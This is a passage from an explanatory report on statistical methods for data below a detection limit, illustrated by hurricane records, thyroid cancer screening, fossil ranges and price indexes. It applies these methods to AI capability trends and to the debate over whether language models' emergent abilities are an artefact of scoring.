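The Tobit likelihood allows the detection limit to differ between systems, but the analyst must know each limit. Amemiya notes that estimating the model is generally impossible when the limits vary and are unknown. An error in the limit also affects the estimated slope. If a test can detect only horizons above two minutes but the analyst believes it can detect one minute, the fit will place the censored systems too low and make the early trend too steep.

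The model also assumes that the errors are normally distributed with constant variance. Ordinary regression doesn't need either assumption to give consistent estimates (ones that approach the truth as data accumulate), but the Tobit model needs both. Amemiya cites a calculation by Hurd in which every observation has a true mean of −1, but half have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half have one of 1. An analyst who sees only the positive values and assumes a single standard deviation will estimate a mean that tends towards −121. This is the worst case Hurd found, and it concerns truncated rather than censored data. Errors that take extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts can also bias the estimates. Correlation between successive errors is less serious. Robinson showed in 1982 that the Tobit estimates remain consistent in this case, although their standard errors need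 adjusting.

Powell proposed an alternative in 1981 that tolerates unequal and non-normal errors. It chooses the line that minimises

$$\sum_i \left| y_i - \max(0,\; a + bt_i) \right|$$

where censored values count as 0. The zeros do no harm here, because the formula compares them with a line that has been cut off at the same limit. In the seven-year example, the line with slope 2 makes the sum exactly zero, and no other line does. The method estimates the median of the systems at each date, and the median does not change when values below it are replaced by a limit that is also below it. Amemiya suggests fitting both models and treating a large difference between them as a sign that the Tobit assumptions are wrong.

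Neither method can recover a change in slope that happened below the limit. If the horizon had stayed at 15 seconds until year 2 and then begun doubling every six months, the record would be the same as in the example, and the Tobit fit would again show steady growth from year 0. The Tobit fit corrects for the false acceleration that substitution creates by assuming a constant growth rate.

### The reversed Kaplan–Meier and Turnbull estimators

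Some methods don't assume a particular distribution. One of them, the Kaplan–Meier estimator (1958), was made for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the last contact. At each time of death, it multiplies the estimated share surviving by the fraction of patients under observation who survived past that time. A patient who leaves the study alive counts only until that date. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, points out that the same method can handle left-censored data if the scale is reversed. The calculation then starts from the highest value and works down.

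Suppose different teams test six AI systems on different suites and report horizons of 16, 8, 3 and 2 minutes, "below 5" and "below 1". All six are at or below 16 minutes and one is at 16, so the estimated share below 16 is 5/6. One of the remaining five is at 8, so the share below 8 is 5/6 × 4/5, or 2/3. The "below 5" system is not counted at 3 minutes because its horizon could be above or below 3. One of the three systems left is at 3, so the share below 3 is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. One of the last two is at 2, so the share below 2 is 4/9 × 1/2, or 2/9. The estimated median is therefore 3 minutes, calculated without inventing a value for either censored system.

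Gillespie and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating population distributions when some data are below a limit of detection*, applied the method to dioxin in human blood and noted that researchers still rarely used it, partly because little software offered it. In a conference abstract, Gillespie, Reichert and Chen recommend it over substitution and over assuming a distribution. As SAS points out, the method requires independent censoring, so the limit a system faced must not depend on its ability. If evaluators used the suite with the five-minute limit mainly for systems they expected to be weak, the "below 5" system would probably be weaker than the calculation implies. The method also performs poorly when more than half the values are nondetects or there are fewer than eight detections, according to *Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data*, a study of chromium in mineral water.

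The seven-year series has only four detections, and Kaplan–Meier estimates a distribution, not a trend. A related test for trends compares every pair of years and counts how often the later value is higher. Of the 21 pairs, only the three among years 0, 1 and 2 have an unknown order, and the later value is higher in the other 18. That is good evidence of a rise and assumes nothing about its shape, but it gives no rate for the censored years. Helsel used a test of this kind on chromium in water, where nondetects became more common over time and added to the evidence of a decline.

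Turnbull's estimator handles more kinds of incomplete data, including events whose dates are known only to lie within an interval. It starts by giving every possible interval the same probability. It then divides each uncertain observation among the intervals where it could belong, in proportion to their current probabilities, and uses each interval's share of the total as its new probability. It repeats these steps until the probabilities stop changing.

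For example, suppose two developers first had a model that passed a certain test in 2023, and a third first had one in 2024. A fourth developer's models were not tested until the end of 2024, when one passed, so it could have reached that level in either year. If the estimated share of developers for 2023 starts at 50%, it rises to 62.5%, then 65.6%, and settles at two thirds, which divides the fourth developer between the two years in the same proportions as the other three.

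Turnbull proved that the likelihood does not depend on where within an interval an event took place, so the estimator cannot determine this. If every developer's models pass a test the first time anyone runs it, the estimator assigns all the probability to the period before that date. Estimating how much earlier they could have passed would require other evidence or an assumption about the trend.

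For truncated data, Turnbull also estimates how many unseen observations, or "ghosts", each visible observation represents. If half of all systems of a given kind would have been visible, each visible one represents itself and one ghost. This method works only if some of the data cover the hidden range, so it cannot be used on a leaderboard where every system had to clear the same minimum score.

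### Delayed entry in survival analysis

Left truncation often arises in medicine when patients join a study after the period being measured has begun. *Penalized regression for left-truncated and right-censored survival data* describes cancer patients who enter a database only after a genomic test, so those who die between diagnosis and the test never appear in it. An analyst who counts the others as under observation since diagnosis introduces what *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls an immortality bias, because nobody in the database could have died before entering it.

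Suppose half of all patients die in each year after diagnosis. A study follows 100 patients from diagnosis, and 50 die in the first year. It also recruits 50 people a year after their diagnosis, the survivors of another 100. Counting everyone from diagnosis gives 50 deaths among 150 patients in the first year, so the death rate seems to be 33%. The correct calculation counts the late recruits only from the second year, which gives 50 deaths among 100 patients in each year, or 50%.

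*Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* describes the same correction, in which a patient counts as at risk only while under active follow-up. In simulations, *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* found that this correction eliminated severe bias even when entry time and survival were related through other patient characteristics, as long as the analysis included those characteristics. The correction would not have been enough if patients had joined late for an unrecorded reason that also affected their survival.

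Estimates of how long AI benchmarks last before models saturate them need the same care. A list compiled in 2024 from benchmarks still in use would omit those that had already saturated and been abandoned. Analysts should therefore count a 2020 benchmark on that list only from its fifth year, and estimate survival through the first four years from benchmarks tracked from release.

### What zero successes rule out

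A chemical detection limit is usually a fixed concentration. On an AI test, whether a weak system registers depends partly on luck, so a score of zero needs a bound of its own. If a system has a probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ tasks, and the results are independent, it fails them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the zero at 95% confidence:

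$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation $3/n$ works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 3%. The exact formula is better for small tests. For zero successes in 8 attempts, it gives an upper limit of 31%, while the approximation gives 37.5%.

A score of zero on a short test therefore rules out little. In the previous section's example of an ability that rises by one log-odds unit a year, the year-5 system had a 27% chance of solving each task, so it would score zero out of 8 about 8% of the time. A forecaster who took that score to mean "no ability" would place the onset at least a year too late. Fitting a Tobit model with a sharp limit would also be a mistake, because it treats the detection limit as exact when chance affects whether a system near the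 limit scores zero. When the number of tasks $n$ is known, it is better to use the probability of a zero score, $(1-p)^n$, directly in the likelihood, with $p$ depending on the trend.

Low scores above zero are worth keeping because they can help reveal a trend. *Effect of censoring trace-level water-quality data on trend-detection capability* simulated pollution measurements with and without the readings that laboratories usually suppress as unreliable. Keeping those readings made trends easier to detect, even when the readings were very inaccurate. Similarly, reporting one success in 200 attempts gives a forecaster more information than rounding the result to zero.

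The bound also assumes that the tasks are independent. If a system fails all eight because it cannot produce the required command format, the eight failures provide little more evidence than one. With $n = 1$, the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing about the skill the tasks were meant to test. If nobody ran the tasks, as with the zeros METR assigned to GPT-2 on HCAST, $n$ is 0 and the formula gives no bound, so the evidence for such a zero has to come from something else known about the system.

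## What happened in other fields when measurement began late or improved?

Researchers in other fields have also had to work out how much of a trend came from a change in measurement, as climate scientists did for Atlantic storms and doctors did for thyroid cancer in South Korea. Palaeontologists estimate how long a lineage existed before its first known fossil, and economists estimate what a price index missed before it included a new product.

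### Atlantic storms

The US hurricane database, HURDAT, lists Atlantic storms back to 1851. Its annual count of tropical storms grew by about 60% per century between 1878 and 2006, and some climate scientists attributed most of the increase to global warming. But methods of observing storms also changed. Vecchi and Knutson explain in *On Estimates of Historical North Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity* (2008) that before 1944, a storm entered the record mainly by striking land or meeting a ship. Aircraft began patrolling part of the ocean in 1944, and satellites have covered all of it since 1966. A storm that stayed far from land and ships in 1880 could be missing from the record, so the early counts are left-truncated.

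Researchers disagreed about how many storms were missing. Mongabay's *Historical records of Atlantic hurricanes are accurate says study* (2007) reported an estimate of at most about one a year, on average, back to 1870. Also in 2007, the hurricane researcher Christopher Landsea estimated that 2.2 a year were missing from 1900 to 1965.

Vecchi and Knutson used old shipping records to estimate how many storms earlier observers missed. They took the tracks of storms from 1966 to 2006 and laid them over the recorded positions of ships in each earlier year. A storm counted as detected if its gale-force winds reached land or two separate ships. By shifting the dates and varying the assumed size of the storms, they simulated 26,650 seasons for each early year. On average, observers would have missed about 3.4 storms a year around 1880 and a quarter of a storm a year in the 1950s and 1960s. The number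 of missed storms also peaked during the world wars, when there were fewer ship reports.

Adding the missing storms reduced the trend for 1878–2006 from 3.8 storms per century to 1.6 (1.4 elsewhere in the paper), which was not statistically significant. For 1900–2006, it fell only from 6.0 to 4.4 and remained significant. The starting year mattered as much as the correction, partly because the late 1800s had many storms and the years from 1910 to 1930 had unusually few, so a series that starts in 1900 begins near a low point.

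Short-lived storms account for most of the recorded increase in Atlantic tropical cyclones. Landsea, Vecchi and colleagues (2010) found in *Impact of duration thresholds on Atlantic tropical cyclone counts* that storms lasting two days or less rose from under one a year in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to about five a year since 2000. Longer storms showed no significant trend, with or without a correction for missed storms. Better observation plausibly caused most of the rise, because ships were less likely to encounter a brief storm.

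Villarini, Vecchi and colleagues (2011), in *Is the recorded increase in short-duration North Atlantic tropical storms spurious?*, tested this explanation against sea temperatures. If the increase in short storms were a response to climate, their number should depend on the temperature of the tropical Atlantic, where many of them form. The researchers found this relationship for longer storms whatever starting year they chose, but not for short storms over the whole record from 1878. They concluded that changes in observation had probably inflated the trend substantially, but did not rule out a smaller real increase.

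Vecchi, Landsea and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century*, applied a similar correction to stronger storms. Between 1878 and 2019, the recorded number of major hurricanes (those with sustained winds of at least 50 metres per second) grew by about 82% per century. After correction, it grew by about 7% per century, which was not statistically significant. The increase since the 1970s remained, but it was a recovery from an unusually quiet period in the 1960s to 1980s.

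Hurricanes that reach the United States provide a partial check, since people on land were less likely to miss them. *Can we detect a change in Atlantic hurricanes today* reports that their number needs no adjustment for missed storms and shows no significant trend since 1900. But they are only a fraction of Atlantic hurricanes, so year-to-year variation could hide a modest trend.

The main objection to these corrections is that they assume early storms were like modern ones. Suppose the Atlantic used to have 8 storms a year and now has 16, and early observers missed a quarter of the storms, recording only 6 a year. The correction would add a quarter of the modern 16, giving 10 instead of 8, so a true doubling would look like a 60% rise. Vecchi and Knutson acknowledged this bias, but they thought their other assumptions, such as that ships never steered away from storms, more often led them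 to add too few storms.

In *Atlantic tropical cyclones downscaled from climate reanalyses show increasing activity*, Emanuel (2021) simulated storms from reconstructions of past climate instead of using storm counts. The reconstructions rely mostly on sea temperatures and air pressure, and all three produced significant increases in Atlantic hurricanes and major hurricanes. Emanuel agreed that the record before 1900 misses storms, but argued that failing to detect a trend in it doesn't mean there was none.

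The reconstructions could also have a measurement problem, because early pressure readings were sparse. The region's potential storm intensity had increased by 6 metres per second, and Emanuel calculated that sparse readings could explain at most about 1.2 of that. So the raw counts exaggerate the long-term rise, but researchers have not settled whether there was a smaller one.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

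Ahn, Kim and Welch, in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014), reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea was 15 times as high in 2011 as in 1993, while the death rate remained stable. They attributed the increase to screening. The national cancer screening programme that South Korea launched in 1999 did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics began to offer cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid to people without symptoms. According to *A decade of thyroidology*, the study also found more diagnoses in regions where more people had scans.

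Ultrasound can find tumours that are too small to feel, so thyroid screening lowered the detection limit. It also greatly increased the number of people examined. In an op-ed that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, Welch wrote that more than a third of adults have thyroid cancer, nearly all of it small. Most of these tumours never cause illness.

If screening explains the increase, it should consist mainly of small tumours. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) examined the medical records of 5,796 patients. Between 1999 and 2008, diagnoses rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, and tumours under 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase. The median tumour shrank from 18 mm to 8 mm. Among patients whose doctors were investigating symptoms, the rate of tumours of 30 mm or more did not change significantly.

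In the study, cancers that had spread to nearby tissue or lymph nodes increased about eightfold. Scans that find small tumours could have contributed to this increase even if the disease was not becoming more dangerous, because more than a fifth of tumours under 10 mm had already reached the lymph nodes. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body increased little.

The diagnosis rate rose from 46.6 per 100,000 in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 after the debate about overdiagnosis, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. Throughout, 300 to 400 people died of the disease each year. It is hard to think of a biological cause that would more than double the number of cancers in six years, nearly halve it in the next three and leave deaths unchanged.

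Over a longer period, mortality was less stable. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, cite earlier work finding that Korea's death rate from the disease rose from 1985 to 2004 and then fell until 2015. Park and colleagues considered it unlikely that better treatment had hidden a real increase in disease by keeping deaths down, because treatment had not improved much. Some of the rise in recorded cases may still be real, particularly in other countries. In the United States, one study found that large tumours had become more common as well as small ones.

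Kim and colleagues also found that the death rate among patients fell from 1.94 per 1,000 patients per year for those diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. The change in screening explains some of this, since adding people with harmless tumours lowers the average even if the same number of people die. But diagnoses fell by about 45% from their peak, which alone would have raised the death rate to only about 1.8 times its 2013 level, and it rose to 3.6 times that level. The most recent patients also had at most two years of follow-up, which gives early deaths more weight. Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors have begun to overlook some dangerous cases.

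### First fossils

Few organisms become fossils, and palaeontologists find only some of those that do. A lineage may therefore be much older than its oldest known fossil. It can also survive long after its youngest known fossil. The youngest known coelacanth fossils are more than 60 million years old, but in 1938 a fishing boat off South Africa caught a living coelacanth.

Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates for Ends of Local Taxon Ranges*, showed how to estimate the size of the gap. Suppose palaeontologists have found a lineage at $H$ different levels in the rock, and the time between the oldest and youngest finds is $R$. To be confident with probability $C$ of including the lineage's origin, they should extend the range backwards by $R$ multiplied by

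$$(1-C)^{-1/(H-1)} - 1$$

The formula assumes that the finds are independent and equally likely at any time during the lineage's existence. Given the date of the youngest find, each of the other $H-1$ finds is equally likely to fall anywhere between the origin and that date. The gap before the oldest find is more than $x$ times the observed range only if all of them fall in the most recent $1/(1+x)$ of that period, which has probability $(1+x)^{-(H-1)}$. Setting this probability equal to $1-C$ and solving for $x$ gives the formula.

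With ten fossil finds and 95% confidence, the extension before the oldest find is $0.05^{-1/9} - 1 = 0.395$, or about 40% of the observed range. If the finds date from 50 to 40 million years ago, the lineage could have begun as early as 54 million years ago. The extension is much longer when there are fewer finds.

| Finds | Extension at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,900% of the observed range |
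| 5 | 111% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 6% |

The assumption of evenly spread finds often fails, because a new lineage may be rare at first and leave few fossils. If the chance of a find is zero at the origin and increases in proportion to the time since then, the 95% extension based on ten finds would fall short of the true origin 47% of the time. Similarly, if an AI ability first showed up as occasional successes that became more common as models improved, a forecaster using the formula would tend to date its origin too late.

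Charles Marshall extended the method in 1997 to cases where the chance of finding a fossil varies over time. The palaeontologist must then estimate how that chance varied, for example from how much rock of each age is exposed and whether the rock formed where the lineage could have lived. Fossils of similar organisms can also help. If rocks just below the first find contain many similar shells but none from the lineage, its absence is better evidence that it had not yet appeared there.

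### Mobile phones in the price index

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a set of goods and services. Mobile phone service went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the official index did not include it until 1998. By then, tens of millions of Americans had mobile phones and prices had fallen a long way. The economist Jerry Hausman examined the effect of this delay on the index in *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI* (1999).

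When statisticians add a product to a price index, they normally start from its current price, so earlier price changes have no effect on the index. Suppose mobile calls made up 10% of telephone spending and became 15% cheaper each year, while other telephone prices stayed the same. A complete telephone index would fall by 1.5% a year, but one without mobile calls would stay flat. Hausman estimated the actual bias in the official telecommunications index at roughly one to two percentage points a year. The official index rose slightly over the decade before 1998, while Hausman's corrected version fell. The effect on the overall consumer price index was much smaller, because telephone service is a small share of household spending.

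Correcting this error requires price records from before 1998, which phone companies and their trade association had. The index also missed the benefit of being able to buy a mobile phone at all. Hausman estimated the value of this benefit using the economist John Hicks's idea of treating a product that doesn't exist yet as if its price were just high enough that nobody would buy it. The product's arrival then counts as a price drop from that level to the actual price.

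Nobody observes the price at which demand would be zero, so economists have to estimate it from the demand curve. If the curve is a straight line and a 1% price rise reduces sales by $e$%, sales reach zero at a price of $p(1 + 1/e)$, where $p$ is the current price. The benefit to buyers is the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the current price:

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{\text{spending on the product}}{2e}$$

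With $e = 2$, the benefit is a quarter of spending on the product, and with $e = 0.5$ it equals all of it. The estimate depends on how demand would behave at prices far above any in the data, so this part of the correction is much less certain than the part based on old prices.

### What makes an outside check useful

In all four cases, the original record could not show what was missing from it, so each correction needed outside evidence about what the instrument could have detected. For storms, this evidence came from ship positions, and for cancer, from tumour sizes and the number of people screened.

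A separate series, such as deaths from thyroid cancer, can also show whether the underlying quantity changed, provided it responds to that quantity and does not depend on the instrument that changed. Deaths in the whole population are a better check than deaths per diagnosed patient, because screening changes the number of patients diagnosed. The number of hurricanes reaching the United States is fairly independent of changes in instruments, but it is too small and variable to rule out a modest trend. For AI, one candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which does not depend on whether the model can complete a whole task.

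Unlike climate scientists, who cannot observe the Atlantic of 1880 by satellite, AI researchers can fill some of the gaps in their record by evaluating old models retrospectively. For models that no longer exist, records of their interfaces and of the tests people ran on them can serve the same purpose as the old ship positions.

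## Are the "emergent abilities" of language models an effect of scoring?

In 2022, a group led by Google researchers reported "emergent abilities", which language models seemed to gain suddenly once they passed a certain size. The charts of these abilities look like left-censored trends, with a long flat stretch at the floor and then a steep rise, but their horizontal axis shows model scale instead of release date. Scale usually means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes).

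The floor causes the same problem whether scores are plotted against model scale or release date, because a small model's zero is left-censored just as an early model's is. Gaps are easier to fill on a scale axis, though, because researchers can cheaply train more small models but can't add to the models released in 2019. They have therefore been able to test by experiment whether the flat stretch hides progress.

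### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted it. Many of the abilities it lists were tested with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model answers a new question without further training. The table gives some of the scales at which the paper placed the onset.

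| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4–5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling word senses apart (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

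Each entry is the first model that scored clearly above the floor, so its scale is only an upper bound on the scale at which the ability began. The two GPT-3 models in the table differ by a factor of 13 in compute, and 4-digit addition could have begun anywhere between them.

The thresholds also depend on how the model has to answer. Training LaMDA models to write out intermediate results began to help with 8-digit addition at 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 3,500 times less compute than GPT-3 needed to add shorter numbers directly. The two results come from different models and training methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and that better training data could lower it.

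A score at the floor can also mislead researchers about what a model lacks. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. PaLM later scored above chance with the same general kind of architecture and about eight times as much compute.

Wei and colleagues considered whether scoring could explain the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they measured cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model gives the correct answer a high probability. Among small models, the loss fell as size increased, even while scores stayed near the floor. But Wei and colleagues thought that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward.

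### The case for a scoring effect

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this possibility into a quantitative argument. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, following a power law $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

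$$p = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)$$

If the answer has $L$ tokens and the test requires all of them to be right, the expected score is about $p^L$, the same formula as for a task with $L$ steps. If the test counts wrong tokens instead, the expected count is about $L(1-p)$. The table applies both rules to a five-token answer, for a series of models whose loss halves with each tenfold increase in size.

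| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance of a right token | Wrong tokens out of 5 | All 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls most at the first step, where the exact-match score rises by less than 2 points. On a 100-question test, the smallest model would score zero 97% of the time. The argument is that an all-or-nothing score turns early progress into very small gains, which a small test can then record as zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo add that having few large models makes the rise look more abrupt.

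They tested this by having four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to emerge suddenly. The improvement was gradual when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. With exact-match scoring but many more questions, even the smallest model scored above zero.

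The experiment with more questions is the better evidence of left-censoring, because it recovers the missing values without changing what the test measures. Neither experiment shows much about the exact shape of the curve, because there were only four models and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also surveyed BIG-Bench. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score, which is the overall rise in performance divided by the typical step between neighbouring models. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate, hand-compiled list, more than 92% of emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. That percentage would also be high if most BIG-Bench tasks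 used those two metrics, which weakens it as evidence that scoring produces the jumps. The benchmark also has tens of thousands of combinations, and some would show a jump by chance.

They then deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that one caused the jump in any particular language-model result.

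Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quoted Schaeffer as attributing the appearance of emergence entirely to the choice of metric. The paper concludes more narrowly that some earlier claims appear to be mirages, and it says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Abilities that stay flat under smoother scores

One objection is that users often need a fully correct answer. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, argued that a smoother metric does not explain the sudden rise in the metric people care about. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made a similar point about policy, which may depend on whether a model can complete a dangerous task at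 all. A smooth metric can make a sudden rise in usefulness easier to predict, but it does not make the rise itself more gradual.

Some abilities stay at the floor even when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested copies saved throughout training and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems and their Chinese translation), models of all three sizes stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Because loss falls predictably with scale, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in scale.

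Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but a model can get 0.75 by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%, and no model beat 0.75 until its loss fell below the threshold.

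A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. If it gives 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the other three, its Brier score averages 1.02. Moving to 25% for every option improves the score to 0.75, although the model has learned nothing about the answers. This weakens another result from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who found that the apparent emergence of several abilities in LaMDA vanished under the Brier score. Some of the smooth improvement they found could have come from the models becoming less overconfident.

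Snell and colleagues also found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, still showed emergence when they used a continuous score based on probabilities. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tracked individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks across five model families. On the science test ARC Challenge, they first measured the probability a model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write. The logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the listed options, the share of questions above that threshold fell to 40%. Converting the result to accuracy lowered the share further, and using the Brier score did not restore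 the lost correlation.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If the other three options get 20% each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 50%, it answers wrongly. A larger model may give more probability to both the right answer and a plausible wrong one, so its score can stay flat or even fall. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. To forecast the score, an analyst would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

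Multiple-choice tests therefore hide some real improvement even under a continuous score, though that improvement may not count as ability at the task. If a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than it did before, but an even higher one to a wrong answer, it has learned something about the subject without getting better at answering the question.

### Measuring below the floor

Hu and colleagues kept exact success as the criterion but allowed more attempts. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers at random until $r$ of them pass, where $r$ is usually 1 or 2. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, PassUntil can detect success rates of around 0.001%, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

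They trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. If the loss on every token of an answer falls with scale at the same rate, the success rate should be roughly

$$P(N) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

with $c$ and $\alpha$ now positive. Taking logarithms twice gives $\log(-\log P) = \log c - \alpha \log N$, which is a straight line in $\log N$. The measurements on three tasks followed such a line closely, including one that earlier researchers had cited as emergent, in which the model names a film from a string of emoji. Hu and colleagues then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the largest one. These are the predictions from curves fitted to each question separately.

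| Task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, series 1 | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Writing short programs, series 2 | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.31% | 0.26% |

This is good evidence that the zeros hid a trend, but it is a limited test of forecasting. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest and still succeeded less than 6% of the time, so the predictions were not tested on the steep part of the curve. PassUntil also does not work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses are far more common than the rare successes it is meant to detect.

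Some tasks did not follow the straight line even when measured more precisely. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster with scale than the formula predicts, and kept accelerating. The other three had missing points because the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts. The need to get several steps right cannot explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task should slow down relative to it, because the hardest step becomes the bottleneck. They suggested that larger models might switch to a better internal method. A curve based on two competing methods fitted the data more closely, but it had more adjustable parameters, and each task had only 20 questions. They called their own check superficial.

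Snell and colleagues looked below the floor by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models left the floor at a smaller scale than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved the onset further down. Snell and colleagues described performance as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a value $E$, after which it improves in a straight line. They modelled the effect of $D$ fine-tuning examples as

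$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C$$

and estimated $k$, $a$ and $C$ from the data. Setting $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then predicts where models will leave the floor without fine-tuning.

They fitted this curve to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored at chance, and its predictions were accurate for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on all four benchmarks. When they left out the more capable copies, they could still predict the onset from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and about 2 times less on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar. They also predicted that Llama 2 models, which solved at most 0.16% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, would start scoring above the floor at around 325 billion parameters. Checking this prediction would require training a model of that size.

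Fine-tuning changes the model, so an early onset after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the ability was already there. The extra training might bring out something the model could nearly do, or it might teach the model the skill sooner than pretraining would have. Snell and colleagues left this question open.

A newer method makes the questions easier without changing the model's parameters. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In another version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each word. They used GSM8K to test a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, scores stayed at the floor up to 10²² FLOPs. With half the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%.

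Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints gave more help, and more help had a similar effect to more scale, so van Adrichem and colleagues could fit one curve to both and read off the score without hints. Using models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and hints from a stronger model, they predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families, on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, hints that showed part of the solution reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

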